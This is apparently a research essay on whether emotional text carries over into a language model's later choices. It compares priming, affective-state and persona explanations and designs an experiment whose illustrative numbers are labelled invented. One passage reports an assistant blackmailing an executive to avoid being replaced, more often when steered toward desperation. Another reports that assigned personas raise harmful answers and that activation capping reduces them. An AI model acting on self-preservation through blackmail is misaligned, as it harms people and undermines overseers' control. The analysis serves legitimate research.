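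Sofroniew and colleagues think attention could retrieve an emotional state when needed, which could arguably be called persistence. The keys and values last, and they are as much a part of the running model as the activations at the current token. If a frightening story still makes choices more cautious a thousand tokens later, it makes little practical difference whether fear was active in between. People's moods may not be continuous either. Someone who broods on a quarrel can get angry again each time they return to it.

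The objection is that a record of an emotion is different from an emotion. Imagine someone who forgets everything overnight but reads in a diary each morning that they are grieving. The diary may well make them sad again, but it would be odd to say that the grief had lasted in the diary. A model's context also contains records of everyone's emotions. The model can retrieve one character's calm as easily as another's anger, and neither has to be the model's own state.

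The phrase "when needed" leaves unclear what triggers retrieval, which matters for whether the stored emotion counts as a mood. If the model retrieves the emotion only when the text refers to the person who felt it, or when the task is related to it, then the emotion is a memory the model looks up. An unrelated gamble wouldn't trigger retrieval, so there would be no spillover to explain. If attention brings the emotion back even when the task doesn't call for it, and this changes gambles, code reviews and moral judgments alike, then the stored record functions as a mood, and it seems arbitrary not to call it one because it is active only intermittently.

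On this view, whether retrieval is indiscriminate matters more than how many tokens the effect lasts. In the reactivation experiment with two people, retrieval was selective, as good reading requires, whereas a mood would be indiscriminate. The 38.6% accuracy on neutral topics may reflect something less selective, but it shows only that a classifier could extract the information. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether that information affected the model's behavior.

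## Could the model simply be staying in character?

The persona explanation of spillover assumes that a model keeps track of who feels what. A frightening story could then change the model's choice in a later gamble because the model treats the frightened narrator as the one choosing.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave the best-known version of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a chat system continues to play whatever character it has been playing. The opening instructions describe the character, and the conversation then adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can unintentionally change the model's role. The model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because it is never fixed to one character. For example, if a player gives up in a game of twenty questions, asks the model what the object was, and then regenerates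 the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

In simplified form, the probability of an answer $a$ to a later task $q$ after a text $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x, q) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid c, q)$$

where $c$ ranges over the characters who might be speaking. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that a model represents these characters explicitly, so the equation describes its behavior and not its mechanism. Suppose a frightened speaker would take a sure sum over a gamble 90% of the time and a calm one 40% of the time. If a story raises the probability that the speaker is frightened from 10% to 60%, the sure sum goes from 45% to 70%. Neither character has become more cautious. The story has only changed which of them the model expects.

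Semantic priming depends on which concepts the text activates, regardless of who is speaking. A firefighter's calm account of a burning building contains as much smoke and danger as a trapped resident's frightened one, so priming predicts about as much caution after either. The persona explanation predicts less caution after the firefighter's account. It also predicts that the effect should end when a new character takes over and return when the frightened character does. An affective state would belong to the model itself, so it should affect whichever character speaks next.

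A chat model normally answers as the assistant. An emotional text could make the model continue as the narrator instead, or it could make the assistant itself seem shaken.

### How firmly chat models hold their role

Researchers can now partly measure the first possibility. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get a direction that runs from other characters towards the default assistant. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When they also steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

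They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the three models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature moved them away from it. Emotional disclosures were among the messages that caused the most drift, and technical questions and clearly limited tasks were among those that caused the least. An unrelated task may therefore bring the model back to its usual role. This would explain why emotional remarks before math problems barely changed accuracy, but the same result would be expected if the remarks had no emotional effect.

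It is less clear how much an earlier role affects the next reply. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than its previous position. But as they partly acknowledge, successive messages tend to resemble each other, so a message about grief also carries information about earlier replies. Separating the effect of the latest message from that of the previous position requires sending the same message after different histories.

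Another of their experiments comes close to that. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful (r = 0.39 to 0.52). So a role can affect the answer to a later question on another subject. However, the instruction to play the role was still in the context, so staying in character was expected. The role itself also mattered, because "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

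Persona and emotion are hard to separate in these measurements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which represent single character traits. Researchers build and use them much as they do emotion vectors. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits, "calm" and "methodical" fell towards the assistant's end of the main dimension, and "bitter" and "mercurial" fell towards the other. A model that drifts away from the assistant persona may therefore also look more emotional.

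### Present speakers and other speakers

The persona explanation works only if a model keeps one speaker's emotion separate from another's. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this, using written dialogues in which they randomly assigned one emotion to a person and one to an AI assistant. They built four sets of emotion vectors by measuring the person's emotion and the assistant's emotion separately during each speaker's turns.

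The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the person or the assistant was speaking. So were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the current speaker's vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other party's. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave similar vectors, as did presenting the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. The model seems to have one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and to reuse both for any pair of characters.

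After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering with the present speaker's fear made the model plead for help, while steering with the other speaker's fear made it say "You're safe". Steering with the other speaker's anger made it apologize. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the present speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" vectors (cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.34). The vector for the other speaker's fear was closest to the present speaker's "valiant" (0.27), but it was also somewhat similar to "afraid" (0.21), which may reflect fear spreading from one speaker to the other. Across all 171 emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), but valence showed no such pattern.

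This gives the persona explanation the mechanism it needs, and it suggests that the same frightening paragraph could make the model more cautious if written in the model's own voice but steadier if it came from a user. A study that averaged over both versions might then record no effect.

This is much weaker evidence that personas cause spillover. The steered replies were greetings rather than responses to unrelated tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues itself, so they may reflect its assumptions about how people react to each other. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant. Shared representations don't rule out an affective state either, since a person can use the same concept of fear for themselves and for a stranger when only they are afraid.

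### The pull of earlier replies

A model may also carry something over from one task to the next simply because it tends to repeat itself. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem in pieces over several turns, or gave them false details and later corrected those details. The models often stuck to their earlier reasoning even after the user had contradicted it. In one example, a user changes the budget for an urgent trip, and the model keeps its plan to hail a ride and suggests spending time looking for a carpool.

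Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. Most followed it closely, and right and wrong answers did so about equally often. GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong answers to earlier replies and the rest to fresh mistakes in the last turn. The share traced to earlier replies is probably lower in ordinary conversations, because the study kept only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once, which made fresh mistakes less likely.

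This contextual inertia would look like emotion or staying in character in a spillover experiment, though it requires neither. A model that has just written an anxious paragraph might keep hedging because its last reply hedged. Inertia would also make text that the model wrote more influential than the same text from a user. Emotion inductions differ in who wrote the text, since Coda-Forno and colleagues used text that a model had written and Ben-Zion and colleagues supplied their own trauma stories.

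The turns in these conversations all concerned one problem, though, so reusing the last answer was often sensible. Inertia may not carry over to an unrelated task. Ho and colleagues found no average effect on the card game, even though they presented the angry scene as the model's own reply, which should have made inertia as strong as possible.

Over longer conversations, a model's trained habits also affect how it replies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models on controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved from a shared starting point to a style typical of that model. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku, for example, changed its partners more than they changed it, and they picked up its habit of commenting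 on the conversation. Ko and Geiping measured style and stance rather than emotion, but their results suggest that a temporary character could fade as the model returns to its usual manner, or last longer if the other party keeps reinforcing it.

### Changing who is speaking

The most direct test is to have a new character do the later task. A model could read a first-person account by a woman trapped in a fire, then a line introducing an accountant in another city who has heard nothing about it. The model then chooses between the gamble and the sure sum as the accountant, and later as the woman. On the persona explanation, only the woman's choice should be cautious. Priming and an affective state both predict that the accountant will be cautious too. Without the return to the woman, a weaker effect could just mean that the extra text had diluted the story. The accountant has to be ignorant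 of the fire because people who hear about a frightening event often become frightened themselves, and a model that predicts people well will reproduce this.

In Berg and Kaiser's experiment with Maya, steering during her visits influenced the model's own choices, which suggests that good and bad experiences can carry over from one character to another. But those choices were about the places she had visited, not an unrelated task.

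An experimenter could also put the same frightening account in the model's own earlier reply, in the user's message, or in a passage labeled as coming from a novel. If the model becomes cautious only in the first case, contextual inertia could explain it, but priming can't easily do so, because the concepts are the same in all three. The fiction label is less useful for identifying an affective state. People still feel sad after a film they know is invented, so an effect that persists despite the label could come from either an affective state or priming. The speaker experiments show that Claude represents emotions in much the same way when the assistant is telling a story, but they don't show whether those emotions affect what the assistant does next.

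Another approach keeps the story but describes the speaker as someone it doesn't affect. The wording must distinguish a character who has no fear from one who hides it. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion but displayed another. These vectors were most active where the text implied an emotion that the speaker didn't show, as when someone in infuriating circumstances says they aren't angry. Steering with the fear version made a man who had received a death threat insist that he feared nothing. Steering against the ordinary fear vector made him sound more cheerful, even as he described the threat. A prompt that asks for a stoic may therefore produce someone who denies fear and still chooses cautiously. The prompt should say that such events leave the speaker unmoved, and the experimenter should look at the choice rather than what the speaker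 says about it. The digital twins show why the description matters, because each answered as a particular person from the start.

Lu and colleagues offer a way to hold the persona steady without adding any words. Their method, activation capping, changes a layer's activations $h$ only when they fall too far from the assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the assistant direction, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Applying this cap at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. If capping also removed emotional spillover, drift away from the assistant would be a likely cause, but not a certain one. Calmness is part of what distinguishes the assistant, so the cap might suppress an emotional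 state along with the drift. If the spillover remained, that would be evidence against the model slipping into the narrator's role, but not against the assistant itself being shaken.

Researchers could also compare a base model with its chat version. The persona explanation predicts that a base model's choices will follow whichever speaker the text implies. If chat training ties the model firmly to one character, it should weaken the effect of other people's stories.

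The available evidence is indirect. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors just before the reply in the base and final versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two versions had similar patterns on neutral prompts (r = 0.83) and somewhat less similar ones on emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.67). Training made emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, and the changes were nearly the same on both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). So the assistant seems to have acquired an emotional tone in addition to what the base model had learned about people. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they steered base models towards the assistant character, which made the models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

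We can compare the two versions' choices fairly only if both can do the task. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, OLMo's base version hardly used even the visible descriptions when it chose a zone.

### Is a character's emotion the model's emotion?

Even if all of these tests favored the persona explanation, someone who believes that models have functional emotions could accept the results and say that they describe how a model has an emotion. A chat model does all of its work as a character, so whatever governs the character also governs the work. In one experiment, an assistant learns that its company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The unsteered model blackmailed him in 22% of runs, compared with 72% with the "desperate" vector added and 0% with the "calm" vector added at the same strength. Such blackmail would harm the executive even if only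 a character was desperate. Shanahan and colleagues, who are wary of attributing emotions to models, concede that the line between acting for oneself and playing someone who does looks "a little moot" once role-play can affect the world through users or email.

This is a good argument for taking characters' emotions seriously, but it doesn't make them affective states of the model. A novelist can write a terrified character convincingly and then calmly fill in a tax return. The terror governs what the character does but doesn't affect what the novelist does outside the book. If a model can make cautious choices for the woman in the fire and ordinary ones for the accountant in the same context, then two characters' emotions are shaping its choices, and neither describes the model as a whole. The blackmail result can't settle this, because the researchers steered the model throughout the run.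 The steering kept the emotion's influence general, which an affective state would have to do by itself.

Unlike a novelist, who can stop writing a character, the model plays the assistant from beginning to end in most conversations. An emotion that belongs to the assistant would therefore reach every task the user sets, as a mood would. The difference between a character's emotion and a mood hardly matters to that user unless the emotion needs to be removed. A reminder of the assistant's role, or a new speaker, should remove an emotion that belongs to a character but do much less to a state that affects the model whoever is speaking.

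## What experiment would separate the three explanations?

Separating semantic priming, an affective state and persona consistency takes several tests, each ruling out something different, but one experiment can combine them. A feasible version crosses four texts with two notes and two speakers, giving 16 conditions, and sets the same three tasks in each. It needs an open model, so that the experimenter can read the probability of every answer and rerun the same system later.

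### The conditions

The materials come in sets. Each set has four first-person texts about one woman in one apartment building:

- An emotional event told without emotion words: she crawls down a smoky corridor and finds the stairwell door hot.
- Emotion words with no event: she proofreads dictionary entries for "dread", "panic" and "terror".
- An arousing but unemotional text: she runs up the stairs against a stopwatch.
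- A neutral text: she collects her mail and waters a plant.

The model then reads a note outside the story. The note either points out what might influence the next answer or, as a control, describes something irrelevant, such as the text's tense. The next line of the story either returns to the woman or introduces an accountant in another city who has heard nothing about her. That character then does the tasks.

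In the close task, the model spends a small budget on either smoke alarms or new lamps. In the distant task, it accepts or rejects a job applicant with mixed references, a decision that has nothing to do with fire but that a bad mood could tip. For the process measure, a short exercise first trains the model to focus on either overall shape or small parts, and the model then matches geometric figures by one or the other. The score is how much the text weakens the exercise's influence on the matching. Under the feedback theory, a negative state should weaken that influence, but copying the story's style should not.

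The model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning, and the letters swap meanings in half the runs. Each score is the log-probability of the answer that a frightening event should make more likely, minus the log-probability of the other answer.

### What each explanation predicts

Each cell of the table lists the explanations that predict a shift relative to the neutral text with the same note and speaker. "Agree" marks cells where all three make the same prediction, so those results can't help us choose between them.

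| Text | Note | Speaker | Close task | Distant task | Process measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Irrelevant | Same | All three (agree) | State, persona | State, persona? |
| Event | Irrelevant | New | Priming, state | State | State |
| Event | Source | Same | Priming, persona? | Persona? | Persona? |
| Event | Source | New | Priming | None (agree) | None (agree) |
| Emotion words | Either | Either | Priming | None (agree) | None (agree) |
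| Arousing | Either | Either | None (agree) | None (agree) | None (agree) |

GPT-4's anxiety scores after trauma stories belong in the first cell, where every explanation predicts a shift. The most useful cell is the accountant's decision about the applicant after the event and an irrelevant note, because only the affective-state explanation predicts a shift there.

An effect in a cell marked "none" can still expose a flaw in the design. If a passage about running up the stairs changes the decision about the applicant, lively writing itself has an effect, and the experimenter has to allow for it.

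The predictions for the source note are less certain. They assume that a model would discount a state as people are supposed to, but the state might influence the answer anyway. The question marks show where the persona prediction depends on how well the model knows human psychology. A realistic character might also correct for its fear once someone mentions it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The first table gives average margins for rejecting the applicant. If the two letters are the only possible answers, a margin of 0.20 means a 55% chance of rejection and 0.80 means 69%.

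| Text (invented data) | Same speaker, irrelevant note | Same speaker, source note | New speaker, irrelevant note | New speaker, source note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Arousing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Emotion words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Event | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

With the same speaker and an irrelevant note, the event's spillover is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The interaction between text and speaker shows how much of it disappears when the accountant takes over:

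$$(0.80 - 0.20) - (0.45 - 0.20) = 0.35$$

This is the persona's share, although the arousing text suggests that about 0.05 of it comes from lively narration. Priming's share is the 0.10 shift that emotion words alone produce with either speaker. An affective state could explain the remaining 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

The interaction between text and note, with the new speaker, is

$$(0.45 - 0.20) - (0.35 - 0.20) = 0.10$$

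The same calculation gives zero for the emotion words, so the source note removes part of the event's effect but none of the words' effect. Discounting predicts this pattern, but a model could also produce it by reasoning about bias.

The second table divides the event's spillover in the same way for all three measures.

| Measure (invented data) | Total spillover | Lost with new speaker | Produced by emotion words | Left over |
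|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close task | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Distant task | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Process measure | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Priming explains most of the shift on the close task, and the persona explains most of it on the other two. The remainder shrinks as the tasks become less related to the story. That looks more like the effect of ideas from the plot that the emotion words don't cover, such as smoke and being trapped, than of a general state. A remainder of 0.15 on both the distant task and the process measure would have been much better evidence for a state.

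These shares depend on the order of subtraction if the routes reinforce each other. The remainder is also only an upper limit on what an affective state contributes, since it includes the effects of anything else about the event that the other texts lack.

### Many samples from few stories

A researcher could run one fire story 2,400 times and get a tiny standard error, but the estimate would apply only to that story. Statisticians call counting such repeats as independent evidence pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers may be independent draws from one model's output without being like answers from different people.

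Suppose the effect of interest is the remainder of 0.15. With $S$ sets of stories, $I$ task items and $K$ repeats of each combination, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{SI}^2}{SI} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SIK}}$$

Here $\sigma_S$, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_{SI}$ are how much the effect varies between stories, items and story-item pairings, and $\sigma_e$ is the random variation between repeats. Adding more repeats reduces only the last term. The table uses invented values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, in that order, and every row has 2,400 runs per condition.

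| Stories | Items | Repeats | Standard error if all runs count as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 4 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

With the single story in the first row, a remainder of 0.15 would look overwhelmingly significant, although another story could easily reverse it. Researchers couldn't detect this problem from the data, because they can't measure how much stories differ using only one. With 60 stories and 40 items, the 95% interval for the same remainder runs from about 0.01 to 0.29.

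*The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives figures from a real study. It scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for flattery and undue agreement, but the responses came from only 350 prompts. The usual measure of the loss is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, takes from survey statistics:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With $\rho = 0.171$, the design effect was 5.15, so the data held as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published standard errors were about 2.3 times too small. Even with unlimited repeats, 350 prompts would have provided only as much information as about 350/0.171, or 2,050, independent responses. The main results kept their direction when the analysis compared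 prompts instead of responses, so treating repeated responses as independent exaggerated the precision here but did not create the findings.

A story and its paraphrases should count as one sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every response to them, which in one analysis reduced 670 rows to 52 units. The digital-twin experiment in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* used one writing request per condition, so its 100 personas show how the effect varies between simulated people but not between requests.

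The analysis should treat stories and items as random factors, meaning samples from a larger population. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argues that psychologists have largely ignored the need to do this. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends a statistical model with random factors for experiments that cross sessions with items. The statistical model has to let both the average score and the size of the effect vary between stories. If only the average score can vary, the standard error will still be too small.

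The number of repeats worth running depends on the measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times with each of ten prompts. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality, and differences between repeats explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) analyzed 287,996 ratings from three small models and found that answers to identical prompts were effectively always the same.

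Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reading the answer probabilities directly where possible, which removes the random variation between repeats. In the 60-story design, this would lower the standard error only from 0.073 to 0.070. Miller warns against making the model less random instead, because rounding each probability to a fixed answer can increase the variation between questions, and in one of his examples it triples the minimum variance.

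### How many stories, and how to choose them

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the usual advice to use dozens of stimuli, arguing that five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully. He also argues that researchers should plot the effect of each stimulus. He reanalyzed a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret, which reported a clear average difference between intentional and unintentional acts. Nearly half of its 20 scenarios showed no such difference. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself, where people may have wanted to get him help rather than to punish him.

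The fire stories could have a similar problem. A story that mentions a careless employee might make the language model reject job applicants for reasons unrelated to fear. A statistical model with story as a random factor would treat this as ordinary variation, whereas a plot of the results by story would make that story easy to spot.

A handful of good stories can't support a claim about emotional stories in general. Six stories and four items gave a standard error of 0.23, larger than the effect in the example. It makes sense to use about 60 sets and plot them all. That is few enough for people to read and check each one. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes choosing stimuli systematically from defined categories, so that others can reproduce the selection. Here the categories could be types of event, such as fires, floods and break-ins.

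With 60 sets and 40 items per task, the full design needs 153,600 short prompts per model, counting both exercises for the process measure. This is manageable because the prompts use only 960 combinations of text, note and speaker, and the software can reuse the stored keys and values for each.

### Matching the texts and checking the induction

The four texts in a set should have nearly the same number of tokens and share the narrator, setting, tense and typical sentence length. Their topics can't match completely, because only one text contains a fire. Just before the task, the proofreading text therefore has to activate the concept of fear about as strongly as the event does. Single-letter answers also prevent differences in response length. In *The Granularity Gap*, longer responses tended to receive higher scores for flattery, with correlations of up to 0.55 within a category.

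Asking about the emotion can change the result. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a study in which sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with life, but not if they had first answered questions about their feelings. The questions may have led them to connect their sorrow with the procedure that induced it. In other experiments, the ease of recalling something influenced people's judgments only if they had first rated how easy it was. Of 204 recent psychology articles with a manipulation check, 88% used a verbal question at a fixed point in the procedure.

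Asking a language model about fear adds the word "fear" to its context, which could affect a later task. An experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the task, then asking about emotion in one copy and setting the task in the other.

### Planned comparisons and null results

With 16 conditions and three measures, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers should register a few main comparisons before running the experiment. Three would cover the explanations:

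- the effect of emotion words on the close task (priming)
- the loss of spillover with a new speaker on the distant task (persona)
- the remainder on the distant task (affective state)

Lin suggests the Holm correction for such a group. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below .017, the next below .025 and the last below .05, and testing stops at the first failure. In the invented example, the remainder has a p-value of about .04, so it would count as significant only if the other two had passed. Lin also recommends registering the study in two stages, first the plan for developing and validating the materials and then the final experiment. Lin further recommends disclosing every prompt the researchers tried and dropped.

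A nonsignificant remainder wouldn't show that there is no state. For that, the researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the remainder lies entirely within that distance of zero. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose that smallest effect.

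The digital-twin experiment had no such test. If the limit is 0.25 points, the effect that lack of control had on people's desire for predictability, the twins' result fails because its 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. Their concern about tariffs passes easily, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.13. But those scores were near the maximum, which can also make a result pass, so the task must leave room for scores to change.

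The 60-story design would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a remainder of 0.21 or more if the true value were zero. A remainder of 0.21 would change a 50% choice probability by about 5 percentage points. Having the same chance of ruling out 0.10 would take between four and five times as many stories and items.

### Replication across model families

Adding stories doesn't show whether the result holds for other models. The effect of a prompt often depends on the model, and Haase and colleagues found that interactions between prompt and model explained 12% of the variation in originality. Researchers should therefore divide the spillover among the three explanations separately for each model before averaging across models. Otherwise, a persona effect in one model and a priming effect in another could look like a mixture of the two effects in both models.

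Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. *GYROval* notes that even with 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%. Several versions of Qwen would add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share much of their training.

Berg and Kaiser used seven models from five families, which is a reasonable minimum. Their method could also provide an arm in which the visible words are the same but the stored keys and values differ. If some spillover remained in several families and also appeared in that arm on the applicant task, wording could no longer explain it. A stored concept of something bad could still explain it, so this arm would also need a sentiment vector from unemotional reviews as a control.
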